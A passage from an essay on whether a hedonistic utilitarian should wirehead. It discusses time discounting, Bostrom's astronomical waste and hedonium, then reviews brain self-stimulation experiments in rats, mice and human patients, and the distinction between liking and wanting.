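An egoist who discounts future pleasure neglects only its own, but a utilitarian who does so neglects other people's. Most philosophers who have written about this think she has no right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) quotes a passage in which Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held that a person's happiness is worth the same whenever that person lives. Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

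Even a low discount rate has a large effect over a long time. At 1% a year, pleasure a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as the same pleasure today. An hour of wireheading today would be worth more than two years of equally pleasant wireheading for someone living a thousand years from now.

Discounting also affects people who are already alive. *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that generations overlap, so a society with pure time preference favours its older members over its younger ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an equally happy life that began 25 years after yours would count for less than half as much.

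Ramsey had sounded less strict in a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, where he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this was almost nothing. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, favours the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and the rate for a whole society in the paper. Using two rates is harder for a utilitarian deciding whether to wirehead than it would be for many people, because she needs a single rate to weigh her own pleasure now against other people's pleasure later.

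Arguments for discounting usually appeal to something that tends to change with time, such as the reliability of predictions. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit (1981) replies that we should then discount for that thing directly. Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, but they don't become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year, and some become more likely to be true. For example, somebody is more likely to have made a safe electrode by 2200 than by 2050.

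Parfit gives a similar answer to the argument that early benefits are better because people can reinvest them. People can reinvest money, but not the enjoyment of a beautiful view, and the same goes for an hour of bliss. An extra pound may do our successors less good if they are richer than we are, but that is a reason to give less to rich people, whenever they live.

Sidgwick did allow for uncertainty, including about whether there will be any people. Mogensen notes in *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?* that the economist Nicholas Stern discounted only for the risk of human extinction, which he put at 0.1% a year. At that rate, pleasure in a thousand years keeps 37% of its weight. In the example of the woman who could help one other person, the gain from abstaining would be worth 422 units and the loss 353, so she should still abstain.

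#### Sacrifice, infinity and family

Many economists think a zero discount rate would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. In a simple model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investment earns 5% a year, and the best share of income to save depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. A nation should save 98% of its income under Stern's assumptions, and 67% under those of another economist, William Cline, who didn't discount future well-being at all.

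Those figures depend on more than the discount rate. In the same model, a nation that doesn't discount should save a share of 1/σ, where σ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Raising σ from Cline's 1.5 to 3 lowers the share from 67% to 33%. Parfit adds that if we think no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should say so rather than change the discount rate. Otherwise, we might choose to prevent a minor catastrophe soon instead of a major one later, even when both would require the same sacrifice from us.

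In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves reports the related reply that future pleasure can be as valuable as present pleasure without anyone having a duty to maximise the total. This lets most people refuse very large sacrifices for the future, but not a utilitarian who thinks she has that duty. She can refuse a sacrifice only because it does too little good, not because it is large.

A more technical argument for discounting assumes that the future never ends. The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that no numerical measure of endless streams of well-being can treat all generations equally and also meet two modest conditions. The first is that a stream ranks higher if it is better for some generation and worse for none. The second is that very similar streams have similar values. But one can question the second condition, or doubt that the future is endless. Greaves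 thinks the most powerful reply in practice is Dasgupta's, that an arbitrarily small discount is enough to satisfy the theorems. A rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year would not change anyone's decision about wireheading.

The best argument for discounting is probably Mogensen's, which starts from family ties. People may care more about their children than their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than later descendants, so they may give each generation less weight than the one before. This doesn't imply that later people matter less in themselves. Mogensen, for example, cares most about his wife but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status.

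Parfit objected that concern for kin should level off, since it is hard to see why the sixth generation should matter less to us than the fifth. He also objected that kinship is irrelevant when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen answers that kinship does seem relevant to harm. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but you have a much stronger reason not to if that person is your child.

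This is a good defence of ordinary people who discount, but a hedonistic utilitarian can't use it. She gives her own child's pleasure no more weight than a stranger's, so she has no special concern that could fade over the generations. For consistency, her rate of pure time preference should be zero, or too close to zero to matter in practice.

### Securing a very long future

With a zero rate, the number of people who might live later begins to dominate the calculation. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many there could be. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and that a computer built around each one could perform 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the number of minds that could exist at once is:

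10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10³⁸ possible lives. Bostrom also gives a more cautious figure that doesn't assume computers can have experiences. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should concentrate on safety rather than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and hurrying could bring space settlement forward by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much expected value as a delay of ten million years. Bostrom used the term *astronomical waste* for the loss from delay, but according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, people now mostly use it for the loss from never settling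 space at all.

Suppose that all eight billion people alive today could spend one year wireheading, for an extra 9 units each, or 72 billion units in total. Bostrom's cautious future, at 1 unit per person per year for a billion years, contains 10³² units. The year of wireheading would therefore lower the expected total if it raised the risk of extinction by even one part in 10²¹.

Bostrom says that his conclusion can survive some discounting. The future can still have great value after discounting, but the case for putting safety before speed becomes much weaker. If settlement began in a thousand years, a discount of 1% a year would still leave the cautious future worth about 5 × 10²⁰ units. But each year of delay would reduce that value by about 1%, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify only about one year of delay, rather than ten million. If settlement began in 10,000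 years, at the same discount rate, the whole future would be worth less than a second of one person's ordinary pleasure.

The calculation also assumes that future lives would be worth living, that a good outcome is better the more people enjoy it, and that creating happy people is as good as making existing people happy. Bostrom considers utilitarians who reject the last assumption and count mainly people who already exist. If none of these people will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. That loss is terrible but comparable to poverty or disease, so preventing it doesn't automatically come first. If some of them might live that long, these utilitarians have a reason to want faster progress as well as safety. They would also have a reason to want a perfect electrode sooner, because it can't benefit people who die before it arrives.

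This doesn't show that a particular person should abstain. Abstaining helps to secure the long future only if her work lowers the risk, and many people's work doesn't. But even a small reduction would be enough, and if there is a real chance that she could achieve one, the 360 units she would give up are trivial in comparison.

### From wireheads to hedonium

Even once the future is secure, a utilitarian who counts all pleasure equally, whatever feels it, should prefer running small devices that feel pleasure, if they were possible, to giving everyone an electrode. A human body is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Suppose that a person uses 100 watts and gets 1 unit of pleasure a year, or 10 with an electrode, while a device could feel 10 units a year on 1 watt. The power that keeps one wirehead alive could then run 100 devices, which would produce 1,000 units a year. An egoist would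 object, because the pleasure would no longer be its own.

If she applies this reasoning to all the matter within reach, she ends up with hedonium, which EA Forum's *Hedonium* defines as the universe's resources arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. Carl Shulman introduced the word in 2012. Smart had discussed a low-technology version of the problem forty years earlier. He observed that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, we ought to reduce the human population to just enough people to look after millions of placid sheep. He found this hard to accept, but he thought it would never be a practical question.

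#### People who accept it

Some people think we should aim for hedonium. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* proposes sending self-copying probes at close to the speed of light to convert the matter they reach into hedonium. *Hedonium is AI alignment* suggests picturing a universe tiled with devices that simulate an enlightened monk at peak bliss.

Qualia Computing grants that classical utilitarianism may eventually imply pursuing undifferentiated bliss, but argues that for the foreseeable future even strict utilitarians must work for intelligent kinds of happiness that still respond to information. The reason is much the same as for the woman with the electrode, since a species lost in undifferentiated bliss would never build the probes.

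The pleasure might also be less than perfect. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) argues that because each improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last, robots maximising total welfare would create many mediocre experiences instead of perfecting each planet. For example, a probe might need one year to make a planet half as pleasant as possible and ten years to perfect it. In ten years it could make ten half-pleasant planets, which together would produce five times as much pleasure per year as one perfect planet. It would have more reason to improve the planets it had already converted once new ones became hard to reach.

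A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows which arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure, or whether a tiny repeating device would feel anything. The same technology could also produce suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson notes that even if pleasure and pain need equal amounts of energy, it may be easier to build hardware optimised for pain. A utilitarian who converted a galaxy too early might fill it with matter that felt nothing or, much worse, suffered.

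#### People who take it to refute hedonism

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues that people accept hedonism partly because they imagine it would lead to a future of happy lives, which it may not. The most efficient way to produce pleasure might be to simulate the moment when someone accepts a marriage proposal and run it on a loop, without the relationship that led up to it. Friendship might also use too many resources. A thousand people who all know one another form almost 500,000 pairs, and each person needs some representation of the other 999. A thousand people each living alone, like Robinson Crusoe, would only have to represent things like trees and rocks.

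The essay argues that if you would reject a universe of blissful butterfly experiences, pleasure isn't all you value, even if nobody could ever create that universe. This answers the possible objection that a mind can't feel pleasure without memories, plans and beliefs, so maximising pleasure would produce something like happy lives after all. The essay draws an analogy with national income. Suppose you thought that national income was what fundamentally mattered, but admitted that raising it would be pointless in a world where this made nobody better off. You would have shown that you valued welfare all along, even if income and welfare always rise together in the real world.

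This is a good argument against people who share the reaction to the butterflies, but it can't persuade a hedonist who doesn't. The essay calls that hedonist's view conceivable but absurd. As with Smart's electrodes, both sides agree about what a hedonist would do. Still, the argument should make many people less confident in hedonism, because the ordinary cases that make hedonism attractive are ones in which pleasure comes as part of a life.

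#### People who aren't sure

Someone who finds hedonism probable but not certain can make large concessions to other views while giving up little pleasure. A reader of the short story *What I did in the hedonium shockwave* thinks that hedonium would be better than a universe of happy people, but that converting existing people by force would be wrong because it would violate their property rights. A strict utilitarian would respect those rights only as far as doing so increased pleasure. However, leaving the Sun and its planets to people who want to carry on as they are would mean giving up only one of the ten trillion stars that Bostrom counts in the supercluster.

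A larger reserve could insure her against the possibility that hedonism is false. Suppose she sets aside 1% of all resources for rich and varied lives. If hedonism is true, she loses about 1% of the possible value. If it is false, she may save most of the value, provided the main thing that matters is that such lives continue somewhere. If instead every additional life matters equally, 1% of the resources saves only 1% of the value, and the right share depends on how likely she thinks each view is and how much she thinks is at stake under each.

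She can also wait before converting the universe, which would be very hard to undo. If she doesn't discount the future, she loses little by taking time to think. Spending 10,000 years on the question would use up only 0.001% of a billion-year future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the same delay would eliminate practically all of the conversion's present value, so an impatient utilitarian might start converting galaxies before finding out whether hedonium is worth having.

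### When can the utilitarian stop investing?

A utilitarian who always puts the future first might never enjoy anything. Ramsey's theory of saving shows why she might stop. He supposed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment that wealth can bring, which he called Bliss, and derived this rule for a nation that doesn't discount:

saving per year × value of an extra pound spent = Bliss − present enjoyment

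In Ramsey's example, a family has £500 a year and Bliss is 8 units of enjoyment. If it spends £200, it enjoys 3 units, which is 5 short of Bliss, and an extra pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. It should therefore save the other £300, since 300/60 = 5. That is a lot to save, but the family still spends 40% of its income because early pounds bring much more enjoyment than later ones. When it reaches Bliss, the shortfall is zero and it stops saving. If it can only approach Bliss, it never stops saving entirely, but it enjoys almost as much as possible.

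Ramsey assumed a constant population in which each person can enjoy only so much. Hedonium, matter arranged to feel pleasure, removes that limit on the total, because twice as much of it can feel twice as much pleasure. A unit of resources then produces as much pleasure later as it does now, so there is no reason to spend any on pleasure while investing it would produce more. The utilitarian should put everything beyond what her workers need into growth and safety for as long as growth continues.

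If the reachable universe is finite, growth must end. Suppose expansion takes ten million years and the resources then last for a billion. Investing takes about 1% of the time, and enjoyment can fill nearly all the rest. Some resources should still go to safety, because with a billion years left, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion adds about a year of everyone's pleasure in expectation. If growth never ended, the maximiser would keep postponing enjoyment forever, like the hedonist whose electrode keeps improving.

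One person can stop working much sooner than her civilisation can. Each year she should compare the 9 units the electrode would give her with what her work would add to other people's pleasure, now or later. A retired woman who could add only 2 units a year should take the electrode, as long as it doesn't use up money or power that would do more good elsewhere.

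## What happens when animals and people can stimulate their own reward systems?

Rats will press a pedal thousands of times an hour to stimulate their own brains, but the rate depends heavily on where the electrode is. Olds recorded up to 7,000 presses an hour with the electrode tip in part of the midbrain, and about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, an area that helps control drives such as hunger. He recorded only about 200 near the front of the forebrain. Each press gave at most half a second of current, so 7,000 presses could keep the current on for up to 58 minutes of the hour.

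A higher rate of self-stimulation does not necessarily mean more pleasure. Olds thought that the top rate at a site probably depended on how many reward cells surrounded the electrode. In one part of the forebrain, the rate jumped to its maximum at 10 microamperes and stayed there when he raised the current to 150, presumably because the extra current reached only cells not involved in reward.

Olds also tested whether the rats sought the current or only pressed out of some compulsion in a small box. He had hungry rats run a maze with a pedal at the end that delivered the current. Their first run of the day averaged over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet received any current on the fourth day, so they had evidently learned where it was and went to get it. In another test, rats could stimulate themselves three times at one lever, then had to cross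 an electrified grid to do so again at another. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to reach the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated to reach food.

### Do animals ever have enough?

Olds let some rats stimulate themselves for a day or two without a break. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went on at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24. So stimulation seems to satisfy rats after a while at some sites but not others.

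More precise methods produce similar results. In optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and activate them with a laser. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let mice press a lever to activate neurons that release dopamine, a transmitter important for motivation and learning. The mice did not slow down the way mice pressing for food do as they fill up.

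Even so, an animal that never gets enough stimulation may not want as much as possible at any one time. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers. Both levers delivered a burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. The rats switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow limits for hours, although they could have driven it up by staying at the first lever. Rossi's mice likewise changed how fast they pressed when the number of presses required per stimulation changed, as if trying to maintain a particular rate of stimulation.

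The animals may still have been maximising pleasure, because the strongest current may not be the most pleasant. Olds found that raising the current in the middle of the hypothalamus could temporarily reduce the rate of pressing, because the current had spread to cells whose stimulation rats avoid. A hedonist would also keep the current below the level at which this happens.

### Do rats starve at the lever?

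In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave food-deprived rats one short session each day in which they could press for food or for stimulation, with no other chance to eat. Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, summarises this and a later experiment as showing that rats will give up their only daily opportunity to eat in order to work for brief, intense stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, and a rat that does so every day will starve. The popular story of a rat with an electrode that ignores its food and presses until it dies omits this restriction on when the rats could eat.

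The short session creates a conflict that a rat with constant access to food wouldn't face. While the rat presses for stimulation, it can't earn food, and it can't make up the meal later. Steven Hursh and Benjamin Natelson (1981) instead let rats earn both food and stimulation in the chamber where they lived. When each reward required more presses, the rats worked harder for food and kept eating, but they cut back on stimulation.

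*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a more recent experiment in which rats received stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that includes one of the classic self-stimulation sites, for up to six weeks without a break. The rats lost weight at first, but the loss levelled off within one to three weeks and they then gained weight. The paper concludes that this refutes the old idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. The result does show that the current itself needn't stop a rat from eating. But these rats got the current whatever they did, so they didn't have to give up stimulation to eat, and the experiment can't show what they would have chosen in Routtenberg and Lindy's box.

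Would a maximiser starve in that box? Suppose a rat cares only about stimulation. If it presses for current throughout each session, it starves after 14 days. If it spends half of each session eating, it gets half as much stimulation a day but can go on indefinitely. With a daily discount factor of γ, it prefers to starve when:

(1 − γ¹⁴)/(1 − γ) > 0.5/(1 − γ)

γ¹⁴ < 0.5

γ < 0.952

At this discount rate, stimulation a year away has about a seventy-millionth of the weight of stimulation today. A patient hedonist would eat first, since it must survive to stimulate itself again tomorrow. The starving rat is either extremely impatient or, more plausibly, isn't weighing stimulation now against stimulation later at all.

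### How rats trade stimulation against sugar and time

*Neural basis of utility estimation* (Shizgal, 1997) describes a more direct way to measure what stimulation is worth to a rat. Shizgal and his colleagues made rats choose between current in the lateral hypothalamus and a strong sugar solution delivered straight into the mouth. The rats took the sugar when the current was weak, even at strengths they would work quite hard for if there was no sugar, and always took the current when it was strong enough. In a further test, five of six rats preferred current and sugar together to the same current alone. The rats behaved as though they valued both rewards on one scale and could add them up.

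The rats responded differently to the current than to the taste of sugar, though. When a rat's gut was full of sugar solution, more of it became much less attractive and sometimes unpleasant, but the current kept most or all of its value. Depriving rats of sodium made salty water far more attractive but had no visible effect on the value of the current. Shizgal concludes that the electrode acts after the brain has adjusted a food's value for hunger or fullness. The rat learns that the lever provides something valuable but can't tell what it is. This would explain why eating satisfies a rat and stimulation in the hypothalamus doesn't.

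Rats don't always prefer stimulation to food. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which rats, kept slightly hungry, chose between brain stimulation and sugar pellets. Depending on the frequency of the current and the number of pellets, they either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference.

Rats show little preference for a longer burst of current over a shorter one of the same strength once both exceed a certain length. Shizgal compares this with a study of colonoscopies lasting 4 to 67 minutes. Patients' later judgements of how bad the procedure had been depended on the worst moment and the end, not on how long it took. A hedonistic utility maximiser instead adds up pleasure over time, so if the pleasure stays constant, it should value 20 seconds twice as highly as 10.

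If the experimenter interrupts a long burst at a well-chosen site, the rat rushes to the lever to restart it. The current therefore still attracts the rat late in the burst, even though the extra length counts for little when the rat chooses between bursts. This counts against the explanation that the pleasure fades after the first few seconds and the rest adds nothing. A rat that gives so little weight to length is not maximising its total pleasure, although it may be following a rule that usually comes close.

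Rats also discount delayed stimulation. Mazur, Stellar and Waraczynski (1987) had them choose between a smaller amount sooner and a larger amount later. According to Shizgal, the value of stimulation seems to fall hyperbolically with delay, as the value of food does, so a rat that preferred the larger, later reward could switch to the smaller one as it came near. But the delays in such experiments last seconds, so we can infer little from them about how a rat would weigh pleasure today against pleasure next month, if it can consider delays that long at all.

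In *Reinforcement delay of one second severely impairs acquisition of brain self-stimulation*, Black, Belluzzi and Stein made rats wait 1, 2, 3 or 6 seconds for the current after pressing a lever, and any press in the meantime restarted the delay. Even a one-second delay severely impaired learning. This was probably because the rats had trouble connecting the current with the press, rather than because they were impatient. The longer the gap, the more other things a rat does before the current comes on, and the harder the connection is to learn. An agent that already understood the device would not have this difficulty.

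### Mice that put up with shocks

Animals differ in how much they will suffer for stimulation. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) trained mice for 12 days to press a lever for laser stimulation of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. All the mice learned quickly. The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a half-second foot shock, which came after a new warning signal. The shock was strong enough to stop well-fed mice from pressing for sugar.

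The mice split into two groups. Of 34, 23 carried on almost as before, with a drop of less than 20%, while 10 cut their stimulation by more than 80%. One fell in between. Other mice went through the same test with cocaine or sugar, and *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* later repeated it with cocaine. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, repeated it with the laser, and had mice poke their noses into a hole instead of pressing a lever. The following numbers persisted:

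| Experiment | Reward | Mice that persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoli and colleagues | Laser | 23 of 34 (68%) |
| Yang and colleagues, first group | Laser | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Yang and colleagues, second group | Laser | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues | Cocaine | 5 of 22 (23%) |
| *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity* | Cocaine | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| Pascoli and colleagues | Sugar | 0 of 13 |

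The figures for cocaine agree well, but those for the laser vary a lot, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues sorted their mice by a different method. The sugar result is less striking than it looks, because those mice were not hungry. Hungry mice might have put up with the shocks.

The mice that kept stimulating themselves despite the shocks don't seem to have enjoyed the stimulation more than the mice that stopped. Both laser experiments measured how many responses a mouse would make for one more stimulation before it gave up, and the persistent mice had about the same limit as the others. They also reacted to heat about as quickly, so they were probably not less sensitive to pain. Two mice that get the same pleasure from the laser and the same pain from the shock should make the same choice if both maximise pleasure minus pain. These mice chose differently, so at least one group is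 probably not maximising pleasure minus pain, unless the tests were too coarse to detect a real difference.

Persistent mice did differ from the others in the activity of particular brain areas. In Pascoli's persistent mice, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, were unusually excitable. Only 5 of 16 mice persisted when given a drug that quietened this area, compared with 14 of the same 16 without the drug. Yang and colleagues found that the superior colliculus, which helps animals react to threats, responded less to the shock in persistent mice. Quietening it raised the number that persisted from 6 of 20 to 16 of 20, and activating it in other mice lowered the number from 12 of 24 to 7 of 24.

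The order of the tests complicates these comparisons. In both experiments with large changes, more mice persisted in the second round of shocks than in the first, so they might have grown used to the shocks. Pascoli and colleagues could partly check for this by also comparing the 5 of 16 with the 23 of 34 untreated mice in their first experiment. The fall from 12 to 7 is small enough to be due to chance, although the persistent mice did take fewer stimulations. Still, it would be surprising if changing a mouse's response to threats made no difference to whether it gave up.

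### Rats that turn down drugs

Even if drugs work as a kind of wireheading, most rats don't choose them over everything else. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories, and 94% preferred the water. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and rats that had already been taking more and more of the drug also showed it.

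Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) offered rats a choice between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and a short time with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose company, including those that had scored highly on tests meant to identify addiction. The preference weakened when the other rat arrived after a delay or when choosing company brought a shock. Experiments in which a lone animal can only take a drug or do nothing are therefore a poor guide to what it would do if it had better alternatives.

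These results might seem to show that cocaine isn't very rewarding. Canchy and colleagues (2021) argue that it is more rewarding than sweet water but comes too late. The rat tastes the water at once, whereas even an injected drug takes some time to reach the brain and have its full effect. Suppose sweet water is worth 4 units and cocaine 10, that cocaine takes 10 seconds to work, and that the rat discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.2 per second. At the moment of choice:

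- sweet water: 4/(1 + 0.2 × 0) = 4
- cocaine: 10/(1 + 0.2 × 10) = 3.3

The rat takes the water. But if the experimenter delays both rewards by a further 20 seconds, the water is worth 0.8 and the cocaine 1.4, so the rat should take the cocaine. The figures are invented, but they show how a rat could value cocaine more than water and still choose the water.

Canchy and colleagues conclude from several lines of evidence that delay explains why rats choose sweet water over the drug. If they are right, the preference reflects impatience more than pleasure, and a patient rat would take the drug. An electrode acts almost at once. That may be one reason why more of Pascoli's mice persisted with the laser than with cocaine, although the laser came on five seconds after the press to imitate the delay of a drug. Pascoli and colleagues suggest another reason, that cocaine also affects transmitters other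 than dopamine.

### What people report

Unlike animals, people can tell us whether stimulation feels good. The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients' brains at Tulane University in 1950. In 1963 he described two men who could stimulate several sites in their own brains with buttons on a portable device. One had narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep suddenly. He liked the button for the septal area, which he said made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, which he said was why he sometimes pressed the button frantically.

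The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that stimulated part of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory. He kept pressing to bring the memory into focus, and it irritated him that he couldn't. Another button gave him more pleasure, so someone who only counted presses, as researchers do with rats, would have wrongly concluded that he enjoyed this one most.

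Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a young man with depression and a history of drug use. In 1972 Heath and Charles Moan reported that B-19 had stimulated himself up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session. He described pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested when they took the device away. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach doubt that the electrode gave him much pleasure. They point out that he seems never to have exclaimed at how good it felt, and that the current mainly made him want more of it and feel sexual desire. But he did use the word "pleasure", so their reading is possible but hard to confirm.

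This work had serious ethical failings. Heath and Moan stimulated B-19 as part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation, and they arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute in the laboratory while they recorded his brain activity. Many of Heath's patients were severely ill people in psychiatric hospitals who could not easily refuse. The operations were dangerous, and some early patients developed seizures and brain infections. The reports are also weak evidence, because Heath had few patients and no proper controls, and the patients depended on a doctor who expected them to feel pleasure.

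Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a clearer case of compulsion. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in the thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to relieve chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. She eventually stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back.

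She did report pleasure, so this was more than an urge to continue. But the pleasure probably did not justify what she did. The stimulation sometimes made her heart race abnormally, and over the years her use of it became associated with anxiety attacks and long periods of inactivity. Her requests to her family resemble the precommitment of a hyperbolic discounter who gives the switch to a friend. They also suggest that, at least when she made them, she thought she would be better off without the device.

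Doctors now use deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted device delivers continuous current, to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease and, more experimentally, severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some place the electrodes in or near the nucleus accumbens, a brain area that receives much of its dopamine from the midbrain. Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008) treated three people with depression this way. When the doctors switched on the current, the patients didn't say they felt better, but one said he would like to visit Cologne Cathedral and another wanted to take up bowling again. This looks more like an increase in motivation than in pleasure.

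Another patient did become euphoric. Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins (2012) described a 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who felt happier as his doctor raised the voltage. At five volts the happiness became overwhelming and his anxiety rose again, so he and the doctor settled on a lower setting that controlled his symptoms. He later asked for a little more because he wanted to be happier, and the doctor refused. Like Stein and Ray's rats, he didn't want the strongest current available. His case is some of the best evidence that a hedonist could gain from an electrode, because he described how he felt at each setting and asked for more on that basis. But it is one man's account of a short test, and a person with severe anxiety may gain more from stimulation than someone who is already content.

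### Liking and wanting

Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson argue that the brain produces pleasure, or "liking", and the pull towards a reward, or "wanting", by different mechanisms. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, which could explain why someone would press a button that isn't especially pleasant.

*Are wireheads happy?*, an essay by the blogger Yvain, gives everyday examples of the difference between wanting something and enjoying it. After eating one Pringle, Yvain badly wants another but doesn't find them any tastier than before. Yvain also loved every second of writing a novel, but could not get started on most days and never finished the second chapter.

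Berridge measures liking in rats by filming their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. When he and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without a feeding tube. But they licked their lips as usual when sugar was put in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for sweet food but didn't show more signs of liking it. Tiny injections of opioids into certain small areas of the brain, however, can increase the signs of liking.

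Berridge and Elliot Valenstein's 1991 experiment bears most directly on wireheading because it used electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, one of the main self-stimulation sites. The current made rats eat eagerly. If it had done so by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more when they tasted sugar, but they didn't, and some showed more signs of dislike. In 2020, Berridge and two colleagues used a laser to activate part of the amygdala, an area involved in emotion, whenever a rat touched a metal rod that shocked it. Some rats went back to the rod again and again, though it is hard to believe that they liked the shocks.

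Shizgal describes a study in which heroin addicts could work for injections of morphine. They worked hard for low doses, although they rated their liking for them at zero. They also rated salt water at zero, but didn't work for it.

#### Objections

A rat's facial reactions to taste may not show what it feels. Rats lick and gape even after surgeons have disconnected most of the brain from the brainstem, so the reactions can occur as reflexes, perhaps without any experience. Berridge grants that "liking" in this sense need not be conscious, but he replies that in intact rats the reactions change with hunger and learning, as pleasure does. That makes them a reasonable indicator of pleasure from taste, but no one has a similar measure of how electrical brain stimulation feels to a rat.

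Shizgal explains the morphine study differently. He proposes that a single brain signal makes an animal continue what it is doing, and that the animal feels this signal as pleasure only if it is strong enough or attracts enough attention. A low dose could then affect what an addict does without the addict feeling it. This fits the finding that the ratings matched the effort at higher doses. If he is right, wanting and liking differ in degree rather than being separate systems, and strong enough stimulation from an electrode should be pleasant. His proposal doesn't explain as well why rats kept licking their lips after losing their dopamine, since they seemed to like food they had no drive to get.

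Dopamine may also contribute to pleasure itself, at least in people. Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine levels, a drug that blocks some of dopamine's effects, or a placebo, and had them listen to music. The first drug increased the pleasure they reported and the second reduced it. This makes it risky to assume that stimulating dopamine neurons could never feel good, though it doesn't show that dopamine strengthens every pleasure, because people enjoy music partly by anticipating what comes next.

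There is strong evidence that wanting can occur without much liking. The evidence that electrodes produce only wanting is weaker, because several patients have described stimulation as pleasant.

#### Why the difference matters to a hedonist

An economist might say that a button has high utility for someone who keeps pressing it. Utility in this sense is whatever a person's choices maximise, so it depends on what they want. A commenter on Yvain's essay points out that hedonistic utilitarians use the word to mean pleasure. A hedonistic utility maximiser does too, so it can't take 7,000 presses an hour as proof that an electrode is worth having.

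A hedonistic utility maximiser has no reason to choose an electrode that produces only wanting, but one might trap it. Suppose the current gives no pleasure, but resisting the urge to press the button causes discomfort. A hedonist that knows this will refuse the operation. If someone implants the electrode anyway, the hedonist may press the button all day to avoid the discomfort. Its best plan is to have the device removed, as long as removal is less bad than the discomfort and lost time it would otherwise face. A wirehead that presses constantly may therefore be a hedonist that regrets having the electrode.

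Most real stimulation probably produces both pleasure and an urge to repeat it. Suppose an electrode gave a rat 1 unit of pleasure an hour, but an urge as strong as 10 units would normally produce. The rat would press the lever as if it were getting 10 units. But a well-informed hedonist would give up the same electrode for a walk that gave 2 units an hour.

The same distinction affects what we can say about tolerance. Rats given an hour of stimulation a day keep up their rate of pressing for months, and one of Olds's rats pressed in the same way every day for eight months. According to *Introducing the PLOS ONE Collection on the neuroscience of reward*, Urstadt and Berridge found that repeated stimulation of one part of the hypothalamus made rats' self-stimulation more effective. So wanting doesn't seem to wear off, and may grow, but pleasure could fade even while the pressing stays steady.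 The woman with the thalamic electrode kept trying to increase her current, as we would expect if her pleasure was fading, but she might have wanted more even if it wasn't.

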